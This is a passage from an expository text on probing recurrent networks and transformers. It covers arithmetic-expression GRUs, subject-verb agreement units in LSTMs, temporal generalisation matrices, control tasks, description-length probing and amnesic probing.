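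Hupkes and colleagues take this as a sign that the network integrates each number more gradually than the procedure does. That is plausible, since the GRU trained on Yelp reviews also took many words to settle after a strong word. Forecasting wouldn't explain the slopes, because a bracket or an operator doesn't change the expected answer. Some of the movement may be probe error, because every symbol changes the state a little and some of those changes inevitably affect a linear probe's reading.

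Correlation is not very sensitive to this kind of misfit. A curve that rounds off every jump can still rise and fall with its target, and a curve that is half the target's height throughout correlates with it perfectly. A correlation of 0.95 is therefore compatible with small errors at almost every step.

Veldhoen and colleagues, who called the cumulative procedure "incremental", also found relatively high errors on the easiest inputs, for the value on single numbers and for the mode on sums of two numbers. A single number requires no calculation, so both procedures give the same value for it, and the errors there aren't evidence for either one. Perhaps the probe's weights mostly fit states from the middle of long sums, which make up most of the data.

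### The wrong sums are hard

A more serious problem appears in sums whose brackets all branch in the same direction. In a left-branching sum, such as (((3 - 1) - 4) - 2), the brackets open together at the start and close one by one. In a right-branching sum, such as (3 - (1 - (4 - 2))), they open one by one and close together at the end. The GRU made much larger errors on right-branching sums. The cumulative probes fitted left-branching sums very well but right-branching sums poorly.

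The cumulative procedure predicts the reverse. In a right-branching sum, no bracket closes until after the last number, so the procedure never needs the modes on its stack, whereas in a left-branching sum it removes a mode from the stack after almost every number.

In 2016, Veldhoen and colleagues had nevertheless said the same pattern was to be expected, because large stacks are hard to use and left-branching sums can be processed locally. That reasoning fits the recursive procedure, which has to store seven numbers during a right-branching sum of nine, but not the cumulative procedure, which they had concluded was the better match. In the later paper, Hupkes and colleagues called the result inconsistent with the cumulative procedure and left it as an open question.

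The excellent fit on left-branching sums is also not evidence for one procedure over the other, since both give identical values there. The evidence for the cumulative procedure has to come from sums with mixed bracketing. On purely right-branching sums, where the two series differ a great deal, the probe for the cumulative procedure does badly.

One possible explanation keeps the cumulative procedure but makes its mode unreliable. Removing the brackets from the two examples gives

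(((3 - 1) - 4) - 2) = 3 - 1 - 4 - 2

(3 - (1 - (4 - 2))) = 3 - 1 + 4 - 2

In the left-branching sum, each number's sign depends only on the operator directly before it, whereas in the right-branching sum the sign depends on whether the count of minus signs so far is odd or even. If the network misses one reversal in a right-branching sum, it gets the sign of every later number wrong until another mistake corrects it. On this account, right-branching sums that contain only plus signs should be easy, which someone could check without training a new network.

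The difficulty may not be specific to arithmetic. *Limitations in learning an interpreted language with recurrent models* (Paperno, 2018) reports preliminary work with another artificial language, in which LSTMs learned to combine meanings from left to right but not from right to left. English has both patterns, as in "Ann's child" and "the child of Ann", and people handle them equally well. Hupkes and colleagues also trained a tree-shaped network, which receives the bracket structure in advance instead of reading from left to right. Its errors grew with the depth of the brackets, whether the nesting was on the left or the right.

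### Refining the hypothesis

In the thesis, Hupkes tried to fix the cumulative procedure. The original version stores the mode on a stack at every opening bracket. Another version uses less memory because it stores the mode only at brackets that follow a minus sign. In a left-branching sum, all the brackets open before the first operator, so this second version stores nothing, which would explain why these sums are easy. The change doesn't by itself explain why right-branching sums are hard.

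The two versions produce the same values and modes, so the first set of probes could not have been used to distinguish them. Hupkes therefore tested whether the networks track the scope of a minus sign, as the less demanding version must. New linear probes predicted whether the network was inside the scope of at least one minus, and how many brackets still had to close before it was outside. Both predictions were very accurate for nearly all of the GRUs and LSTMs tested.

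Hupkes concludes that the networks found the shortcut, but the probes support this less firmly than the thesis suggests. A network with the full stack might pass the same test, because the stack also determines the scope. The network is inside a minus sign's scope whenever the current mode or any stored mode is minus. The ease of left-branching sums is better evidence for the shortcut.

Probes on the best GRU's gates add some support. A gate controls how the state changes, so the scope of a minus sign should be more useful there than the running total. The probes recovered the scope much better than the mode, and they hardly recovered the total at all. In the hidden state, the probe for scope spread its weight over several entries, but a single entry could predict the scope almost perfectly. As with the sentiment unit, the size of a probe's weights was a poor guide to how many entries it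 needed.

### What beating one rival establishes

The experiment gives good evidence that this GRU's states are closer to a running total with a mode than to a series of finished brackets. Even if the network uses what the probes can decode, this doesn't show that it follows the cumulative procedure. A running total that decays slightly at every step, or one that sometimes misses a minus sign, might match the states better than the exact procedure, and the experiment tested neither. Hupkes notes that, in general, probes can only confirm or reject hypotheses that a researcher has already thought of.

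The same limit applies to some methods that don't train a probe for one chosen value. *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (2019), which also uses arithmetic expressions as a test case, measures how closely similarity in the expressions' structure matches similarity in their neural representations. A researcher still has to decide which structure to compare.

Sometimes every candidate on the list is wrong. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. They first guessed that the state stores the symbol at each position in a separate set of directions, and then that it stores pairs of neighbouring symbols this way. To test each guess, they replaced the part of the state that should hold a symbol and checked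 whether the output changed as predicted. In the two smallest networks, with 48 and 64 entries, it did so at most 1 percent of the time under either guess, although the networks repeated at least 95 percent of sequences perfectly.

The researchers found a better hypothesis only after looking at the gates, which closed gradually as the sequence went on. The small networks stored the symbols in the same directions but at different scales, a little like the digits of 352, which count for hundreds, tens and units. Interventions based on this idea worked 83 and 87 percent of the time. The first two hypotheses were both wrong, so testing only those and picking the one with the higher score would still have given a wrong answer.

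A longer list of candidate procedures makes the test harder to pass by accident. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to track the order of a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. They listed four possible procedures and predicted the probe results at each layer for each one. If the model applied the rearrangements one at a time, the share of correct answers should rise steadily with depth. If it combined neighbouring rearrangements, then combined the results, the share should roughly double with each layer. They also made separate predictions for interventions.

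Two of the four procedures matched, and the probes and interventions agreed about which procedure each model used. Even so, Li, Guo and Andreas call these signatures "necessary, but not sufficient", since the real mechanism could be more complicated than any of the four.

They also found that models could learn different procedures when only the order of the training data changed. The correlations of 0.95 and 0.52 come from the best of 20 GRUs. Each GRU started from different random weights and trained on a different sample of sums, so some of the others may have computed their answers by a different procedure.

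## Can the same probe be used at every word?

A fixed probe works at every word only if the network stores the property in the same form throughout the text. If the form changes, the probe's accuracy can fall to chance, or its predictions can reverse, while the network still holds the information.

Suppose a network has to retain a yes-or-no fact y, equal to 1 or -1, and that its state after word t is

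h_t = y d_t + everything else

where d_t is the direction that carries the fact at that point. A probe fitted at word 1 will have weights w roughly in line with d_1. At word t, the fact contributes

y (w·d_t)

to the probe's logit. If d_t still equals d_1, the probe works as before. If d_t is at right angles to w, the contribution is zero and the probe can only guess, although a new probe fitted at word t would find the fact easily. If d_t points the opposite way, the old probe will usually be wrong. The curve alone can't tell us whether the network has lost the fact or only moved it.

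Grammatical number suits this question better than sentiment, because a subject's number stays fixed while the sentiment expressed so far changes from word to word. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the subject is plural from "keys" onwards, so any change in a probe's output after that word must come from the network or the probe.

### From the subject to the verb

Giulianelli and colleagues probed an LSTM with two layers of 650 units each, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text and then released. After "The keys to the cabinet", it should give "are" a higher probability than "is". "Cabinet" makes this harder because it is singular and closer to the verb than "keys" is. A noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number is called an attractor. According to the review *Language Models as Models of Language*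 (2024), LSTMs were almost perfect when the subject and verb were close together but did much worse on sentences like "The farmer near the parents smiles".

Giulianelli and colleagues trained their probes to tell whether the main verb was singular or plural, using 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. They tested the probes separately on sentences where the LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability and sentences where it gave the wrong form a higher probability. Probes on the second layer's hidden state averaged 90 percent accuracy on the sentences the LSTM got right and 62 percent on those it got wrong. So the probes detect something related to the network's choice of verb form, though a confusing sentence could also cause the probe and the network to fail for separate reasons.

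The probes were most accurate at or just after the subject and the verb, and less accurate in between. But when the LSTM predicts the correct verb form despite an attractor, it must usually have retained the subject's number through the words in between. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that the LSTM stored the number in a different form at those words.

### The temporal generalisation matrix

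They tested this with a method from neuroscience. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, describe it for recordings of brain activity. The researcher trains a separate probe at each moment and tests every probe at every moment, which gives a square table of scores. Here is an invented example for sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", with accuracy in percent:

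| Trained at | Tested at "keys" | "to" | "the" | "cabinet" | "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "keys" | 98 | 68 | 60 | 54 | 61 |
| "to" | 66 | 92 | 90 | 84 | 58 |
| "the" | 61 | 90 | 92 | 86 | 60 |
| "cabinet" | 55 | 85 | 88 | 90 | 62 |
| "are" | 63 | 57 | 59 | 61 | 97 |

The diagonal, from 98 to 97, shows that a probe trained at any given word can recover the number at that word. The top row shows that the probe from "keys" works poorly two words later. The three words in the middle form a block of high scores, so their probes are nearly interchangeable.

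The diagonal alone can't distinguish a single lasting pattern of activity from a chain of short-lived ones. King and Dehaene simulated both and got the same diagonal. In the full matrix, the lasting pattern fills a square, while the chain forms a narrow band. Scores below chance indicate a pattern that has reversed.

Giulianelli and colleagues built such a matrix for the second layer's cell state, using sentences in which the attractor came three words after the subject and the verb came six words after the subject. On sentences the LSTM got right, the probes trained at the subject and at the verb transferred poorly to other positions. Probes trained on the words in between worked about equally well across that span, with a slight dip at the attractor. The probe trained just after the attractor transferred best. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the LSTM has a short-lived "surface"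 code around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" code for the words that follow.

Some of the poor transfer could come from a shift in all the network's states between words, rather than a change in how it encodes number. Suppose a probe gives plural sentences a logit of 2 and singular ones -2 at the subject. At the next word, a preposition shifts all the states, and the same probe gives 7 and 3. It now labels every sentence plural, so its accuracy is 50 percent, although it still ranks every plural sentence above every singular one. King and Dehaene therefore prefer the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen plural sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen singular one. In this example, the AUC would still be 1. Giulianelli and colleagues reported accuracy, so we can't tell from their matrix whether the states shifted in this way or the encoding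 changed.

In the test sentences, an attractor always has the opposite number to the subject, so a probe trained at or after the attractor could score well by detecting the attractor's number and reversing it. But probes trained on the two words before the attractor couldn't have learned to do this, and they also transferred well, so the steady code seems to be real.

Codes that change over time also appear in human listeners. In *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of matrix to magnetic recordings from 21 people listening to stories. They could decode the features of a speech sound for 184 milliseconds, but each pattern of activity was stable for only about 64 milliseconds. They suggest that passing the information from one pattern to the next keeps successive sounds from overlapping.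 A recurrent network has a similar problem because it has to store each new word in the same state vector as the earlier ones.

### Where the errors begin

On sentences the LSTM got wrong, the diagonal scores were already lower at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues infer that an important part of the problem is how the LSTM first encodes the subject.

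After the attractor, the scores on these sentences fell below chance. This suggests that the states look like those for a subject of the opposite number, as we would expect in sentences where the LSTM later predicts the wrong verb. Giulianelli and colleagues take the low scores to mean that the states no longer contain information about number, but in that case the probe would score about 50 percent.

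A probe may score low at the subject even if the network handled it correctly. "Species" and "series" look the same in the singular and the plural, so the network and the probe often have no way to determine the number at that word. Wikipedia sentences with such subjects would probably be overrepresented among the errors. Giulianelli and colleagues don't report which subjects led to errors.

### Nudging the state

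If the number is wrong at the subject, correcting it there should help at the verb. Giulianelli and colleagues paused the LSTM after the subject and used probes to predict the number of the verb. They compared each prediction with the correct label, changed the state slightly to reduce the error, and let the LSTM read on. For a logistic-regression probe, a step of this kind is

h' = h + 0.5 (y - p) w

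where y is now 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and p is the probe's probability of "plural". The expression resembles the one for fitting a probe, except that the weights stay fixed and the state moves. Suppose the subject is plural, p is 0.30 and the squared length of w is 4. The logit then rises by 0.5 × 0.7 × 4 = 1.4, and p goes from 0.30 to 0.63. If p had already been 0.95, the logit would have risen by only 0.1.

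They changed the hidden state and the cell state in both layers, once per sentence. The test set had 41 original sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type so that the meaning couldn't give the verb away. The counts below are worked out from the percentages:

| Sentences | Correct without the nudge | Correct with the nudge |
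|---|---|---|
| 41 original | 78.1% (32) | 85.4% (35) |
| 369 nonsense | 70.7% (261) | 75.6% (279) |

In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the LSTM at first gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The nudge hardly affected the probabilities of the words before the verb, but it lowered the log probability of "suggest" from -5.70 to -6.44 and left that of "suggests" almost unchanged.

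The nudge used the correct label, so neither the LSTM nor the probe achieved the higher accuracy alone. Someone who didn't know the right verb form couldn't use the method to correct the network.

Still, supplying the label after the subject doesn't guarantee the right verb several words later. The LSTM had to carry the change forward with its own weights and turn it into a different prediction. If the probe's direction had been unrelated to the choice of verb, the nudge should have made no systematic difference. Probes on later states also became more accurate, as did probes on the gates, which the researchers had not changed directly, so the change had spread through the network's ordinary processing.

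This is good evidence that the LSTM uses at least part of the probe's direction. It doesn't show that the LSTM normally stores number along exactly that direction, because w has 650 weights per state vector and a few of them could account for the whole effect. Giulianelli and colleagues don't report a nudge towards the wrong label, which would have been a useful comparison because it should turn right answers into wrong ones. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) did reverse the number in BERT, an early transformer, and its verbs went from 91.7 percent correct to 84.6 percent incorrect.

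With the nudge, the network got only three more of the original sentences right. The gain of 18 on the nonsense sentences is more convincing, though these come in groups of nine with the same structure. About 90 of the 108 errors on nonsense sentences remained, so either the nudge was often too weak or many errors arise after the subject.

### Two units that carry the number

Further work on the same LSTM helps explain the surface and deep codes. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn. Two second-layer units stood out. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet" fell from 92.0 to 48.0 percent. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets" fell from 87.2 to 54.2 percent. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit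 988 only for singular ones, and neither mattered much when the verb came soon after the subject.

These units use their gates to retain the subject's number despite the attractor. The input gate opens at the subject so that its number can be stored, then largely closes so the attractor can't overwrite it. The forget gate stays open and preserves the stored value until the verb. A third unit, unit 1150, is active from the subject to the verb, and its unusually strong connections to these gates keep the input gate largely closed and the forget gate open.

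At least ten other units also encode number, but they switch to the number of each new noun. To see how this affects probes, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues trained them at the subject and tested them at later words. A probe that used only unit 776 or only unit 988 stayed accurate throughout. The AUC of a probe that used all the other units fell almost to zero at the attractor, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of sentences the wrong way round.

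A toy state with two entries shows how this affects a probe on the whole state. Entry A is 1 if the subject is plural and -1 if it is singular. Entry B is 3 if the latest noun is plural and -3 if it is singular. At "keys", the state is (1, 3). A probe trained there gives more weight to B because B has the stronger signal, even though only A will still hold the subject's number at later words. With weights (1, 3), its logit is 1 + 9 = 10. At "cabinet", the state is (1, -3) and the logit is 1 - 9 = -8. The probe now indicates a singular subject, although entry A hasn't changed.

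So poor transfer from the subject doesn't prove that the LSTM converts the number from one code into another. The steady code may be present from the start, alongside a stronger signal that soon becomes misleading. Brain recordings suggest the same possibility. In *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing*, Parthasarathy, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex whose overall code changes after a distraction, and found a small set of directions in which the memory kept the same form throughout.

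The two studies of the LSTM disagree somewhat about where its errors arise. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues observed that the long-range units almost always encoded the right number even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb, which places the error near the verb rather than at the subject. They suspect interference from the units that track the latest noun. They describe the observation as qualitative, and it may be specific to their generated sentences, whose subjects are plain nouns like "boy". Both accounts could be right for different sentences.

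Similar number units appear in other networks. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) examined 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor, removing two units was enough on average to reduce accuracy to chance. The gates of the most important unit followed the same pattern in 19 of the 20 networks.

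Because the network relies on so few units, it can have trouble tracking two nouns at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", it has to retain the number of both "boy" and "farmer". Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the long-range units would already be storing the number of "boy", so the network could not reliably store the number of "farmer". The Italian network did score below chance on the inner verb ("watches" in this example) in sentences of this kind. A probe for the number of "farmer" might therefore fail because the network has lost the information, in which case changing the probe would not help.

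### Checking a sentiment curve

A fixed probe is fairly safe to use on a recurrent network trained to classify reviews, because the line along which the network keeps its running total of sentiment hardly changes during a review. It changes only briefly, for example in the few words after "not". A fixed probe is less safe on a language model trained without sentiment labels, because nothing in that training requires the model to represent sentiment along the same direction throughout a review.

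A researcher can check by training a probe at each word position and testing it at all the others, which gives a matrix of scores. Every position should use the same reviews, for example only those with at least 150 words, so that review length doesn't affect the comparison. AUC is a better score than accuracy here. But word 50 may be "not" in one review and "the" in another, so a matrix organized by word position will average away short-lived changes. Giulianelli and colleagues avoided this by lining up their sentences at the subject. For reviews, one could line up the states at "not" or "but" and test the probes over the next ten words.

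If a probe trained at one position fails elsewhere, it makes sense to try one trained on all positions before switching to a separate probe for each. In the toy example, training on "cabinet" as well as "keys" would move the weight from B to A. If the shared probe is nearly as accurate as the separate ones, the network stores the information in a form that lasts from word to word, and the shared probe can find it. If the shared probe is much less accurate, separate probes may be necessary, but then a jump in the curve between two words could come from the change of probe.

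To test whether a network has lost an early opinion or now stores it in a different form, one could give it matched texts that open with "I loved it" or "I hated it" and continue with the same neutral words. If a new probe trained on the network's state twenty words later can tell the openings apart and the old probe can't, the information has changed form. Retraining a probe at word 50 on the review's label isn't enough, because words 30 to 50 may reveal the verdict even if the network no longer stores the opening.

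The same caution applies to transformers, which keep a separate vector for each word. In BERT's top layers, Hao and Linzen could not change the verb using number directions learned at the subject, but using directions learned at the verb's position lowered accuracy to 7.6 percent. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, likewise found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions from a noun did not harm agreement.

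Even a well-tested probe can start to give reversed results over a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3, a Google language model, to separate true answers from false ones. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about consciousness it now rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The researchers would have missed this if they had tested the probe only on general questions. The test reviews for a sentiment probe should therefore include passages where the curve matters most, such as negations, changes of subject and praise for a different film.

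## What do a probe's success and failure prove?

If a probe classifies reviews accurately at every word, sentiment is decodable from the hidden state. It takes further evidence to show that the network worked out the sentiment itself, and different evidence to show that it uses what the probe finds. Suppose the state after "The food was awful" contains only a trace of the word "awful". A probe can learn from its training labels that this trace predicts a negative review. Sentiment is then decodable, but the probe, not the network, has linked the word to a negative review. If the network's task is to sort texts by topic, the trace may have no effect on its output.

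Belinkov says the problem arises because the network and the probe are trained separately. The network's original task plays no part in fitting the probe, so a high score shows only a correlation between the network's states and the property.

### How much can the probe do alone?

A recurrent network with random weights hasn't learned anything about sentiment, but a probe on its states can still do well. While the state's entries are small, tanh hardly changes them, and the simple recurrent network's state is approximately

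h_t ≈ W x_t + U W x_{t-1} + U² W x_{t-2} + ...

if we leave out the constant vector. The probe's logit is then

w·h_t + b ≈ b + w·W x_t + w·U W x_{t-1} + w·U² W x_{t-2} + ...

Each term after b is a score for one recent word. If the word vectors already separate positive words from negative ones, training can set w so that "awful" gets a negative score and "superb" a positive one. The probe is then close to a bag-of-words model of the last few words.

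A probe's accuracy can be compared with two baselines: a bag-of-words model trained on the same openings, and the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. Suppose that after 50 words the probe on the trained network and the bag-of-words model both score 78 percent, while the probe on the untrained copy scores 66. A tally of words is then enough to explain the first probe's accuracy, but the tie doesn't show whether the network or the probe does the tallying. The 12-point gap between the two probes suggests that training taught the network to do at least part of it, because the probe couldn't build an equally good tally from the untrained copy's random states.

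Negation allows a sharper test. Let v be 1 for "awesome" and -1 for "awful", and let n be 1 after "not" and 0 otherwise. If the state stores v and n in separate entries, a linear probe computes av + bn + c and has to satisfy four conditions:

| Phrase | Condition |
|---|---|
| awesome | a + c > 0 |
| awful | -a + c < 0 |
| not awesome | a + b + c < 0 |
| not awful | -a + b + c > 0 |

Adding the first and last conditions gives b + 2c > 0, while adding the middle two gives b + 2c < 0, so no linear probe can get all four phrases right. A probe with a hidden layer can, because the hidden layer can combine "not" with the adjective. A stronger probe can therefore detect more information, but its success is weaker evidence that the network combined the words. If a linear probe gets all four phrases right, the network must already have combined them. The untrained baseline is still useful in that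 case, because a large random network produces some combinations by chance.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared probes on trained and untrained layers of ELMo, a language model whose two upper layers are bidirectional LSTMs. A linear probe that labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech scored 97.2 percent on ELMo's first LSTM layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained LSTM that received the same word vectors, so training the layer added less than a point. The gain was larger for finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, which requires more context. A similarly simple probe scored 89.7 percent on the trained layer and 79.9 percent on the untrained one.

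The same baseline is worth running for other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions.

### Control tasks and selectivity

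A control task keeps the trained network's states but replaces the labels with meaningless ones. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. The network couldn't have learned these labels, so the probe had to memorise them word by word. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task - accuracy on the control task

The linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the meaningless control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. Reducing it to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy on the real task nearly unchanged at 97.2 percent. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off entries during training,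 did not reliably raise selectivity.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower on ELMo's second LSTM layer (96.6 percent) than on the first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there even if that layer represented parts of speech no better than the second.

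Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. For sentiment, one could take the word weights of a bag-of-words model, shuffle them among words of similar frequency, and label each review by its new total. "Awful" might now count as mildly positive and "train" as very negative. Suppose one probe scores 84 percent on real sentiment and 82 on shuffled sentiment, while another scores 83 and 58. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 2 points for the first probe and 25 for the second, so we learn more about the network from the second.

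Some researchers dispute the use of selectivity to choose probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, note that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is also part of learning a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where the measure seems to fail. Its method, which obtains labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48 percent on a control task. Selectivity would have ranked it last among the methods compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels.

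### A state can't hold more than the text

Pimentel and colleagues also challenge the preference for simple probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which the state reduces our uncertainty about the label:

I(Y; h) = H(Y) - H(Y | h)

H(Y) is the uncertainty before we see the state, and H(Y | h) is the average uncertainty afterwards, both in bits. If half the reviews are positive, H(Y) is 1 bit. If every state implies either a 90 or a 10 percent chance of a positive review, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so seeing the state removes the other 0.53 bits.

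A probe gives a lower bound on this quantity because its expected loss in bits equals H(Y | h) plus a penalty for the mismatch between its probabilities and the true ones. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.70 bits, the state supplies at least 0.30 bits. If a stronger probe lowers the loss to 0.60, the bound rises to 0.40. The best probe for this purpose is the one with the lowest loss on new data, however complex it is.

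But the network computes its state from the text, and computation can't add information about the label:

I(Y; h_t) ≤ I(Y; x_1, ..., x_t)

By the data-processing inequality, a network's state cannot carry more information about a label than the text it was computed from. If every text leads to a different state, one could in principle recover the text from the state, so the two carry the same amount of information about the label. Pimentel and colleagues prove this equality for BERT under that assumption. A perfect probe would then measure how much the text reveals about its label and nothing about the network, so an untrained network could give the same result.

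For a recurrent network, the inequality always holds but the equality can fail, because computers store numbers with limited precision. If a trace of size 1 shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each word, it is about 0.00000001 after 175 words. If the computer adds that to an entry of about 0.5 in ordinary 32-bit precision, the trace is lost to rounding. It would be too small for a practical probe to find long before that.

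A trained network's distinguishing feature is therefore how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues say ease of extraction needs a proper definition, but don't attempt one. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for judging a probe's accuracy and complexity together, because a framework that ignores the trade-off between them is easy to game.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from a network's states. In their example, Alice and Bob both have the states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, sending a label takes -log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. This is 0.15 bits at p = 0.9 and 1 bit at p = 0.5. But Bob doesn't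 have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

In the simpler of their two methods, Alice sends a small first block of labels without using a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The description length is

L = t_1 log₂ K - Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1)

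where t_1 is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Here is an invented example with 1,000 reviews and two classes:

| Reviews in the block | Bits per label, real sentiment | Bits per label, shuffled sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 600 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Total bits | 500 | 795 |

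Even if a probe trained on all 1,000 reviews were equally accurate on both tasks, the shuffled labels would have a longer code because the probe needs more examples to learn them.

Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with a large probe and the part-of-speech tasks that Hewitt and Liang had used:

| States | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
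|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random labels than with real ones, but the random labels took about 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Code length also separated trained from untrained layers more clearly than accuracy did. In a second experiment on parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8 percent for ELMo's first LSTM layer and 95.7 percent for a random replacement, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

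For a sentiment curve, each block should contain whole reviews, just as training and test sets should.

A short description length is good evidence that the property is easy to read from the network's states, but weaker evidence that the network uses the property. Belinkov cites one study in which properties with shorter descriptions were more likely to guide a model's predictions, but this is a correlation.

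### Information that the task doesn't need

Networks can encode properties that are useless for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the decision. In other versions, every subject or every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the ordinary data.

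They then probed the sentence vectors for the property they had held constant. Guessing would score 50 percent. These are the results for a bidirectional LSTM that represents a sentence by its last state:

| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80.43% | 78.44% |
| Number of the subject | 81.52% | 78.90% |
| Number of the object | 72.65% | 72.82% |

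The probe found the property almost as well when the property had been useless to the network during training. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, starting with random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy for tense from 74.61 to 62.96 percent. But even with random vectors, holding tense constant in training changed the accuracy by only about one percentage point. Training on a constant property doesn't penalise the network for keeping information about it, which helps explain the small difference.

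Ravichander and colleagues trained an LSTM on an artificial task, deciding whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although its presence was irrelevant to the task. Smaller LSTMs retained less of this information.

This problem is more serious for a second probe on the same network that looks for something other than sentiment, because sentiment is obviously relevant to a sentiment classifier. The second probe might detect a film's genre or a review's tense, and the classifier might ignore both. Even for sentiment, the probe and the network may rely on different parts of the state. In the language model trained on Amazon reviews, a probe worked almost as well without the sentiment unit as with it.

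### Removing the information

The natural reply is to change the state and see what happens to the output. The earlier agreement experiment did this by nudging an LSTM's state towards the right verb form. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead removed a property from BERT's vectors. For a two-class probe with weights w, removing its direction means replacing h with

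h' = h - (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Now w·h' = 0, so this probe gives the same output for every vector. Another direction may still encode the property, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on the remaining vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection.

They then measured how well BERT still predicted words from its last layer. Its normal accuracy was about 94 percent. Because removing anything might do damage, they also removed equally many random directions:

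| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Type of named entity | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
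| End of a phrase | 83.09% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did not harm the network's predictions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score doesn't mean the network uses the property later on. They also found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, but a moderate correlation would have been hard to detect with only six properties.

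In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so information about phrase boundaries had little to add. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy started at 57.71 percent. Removing information about phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. The corresponding random removals lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess a word from its context.

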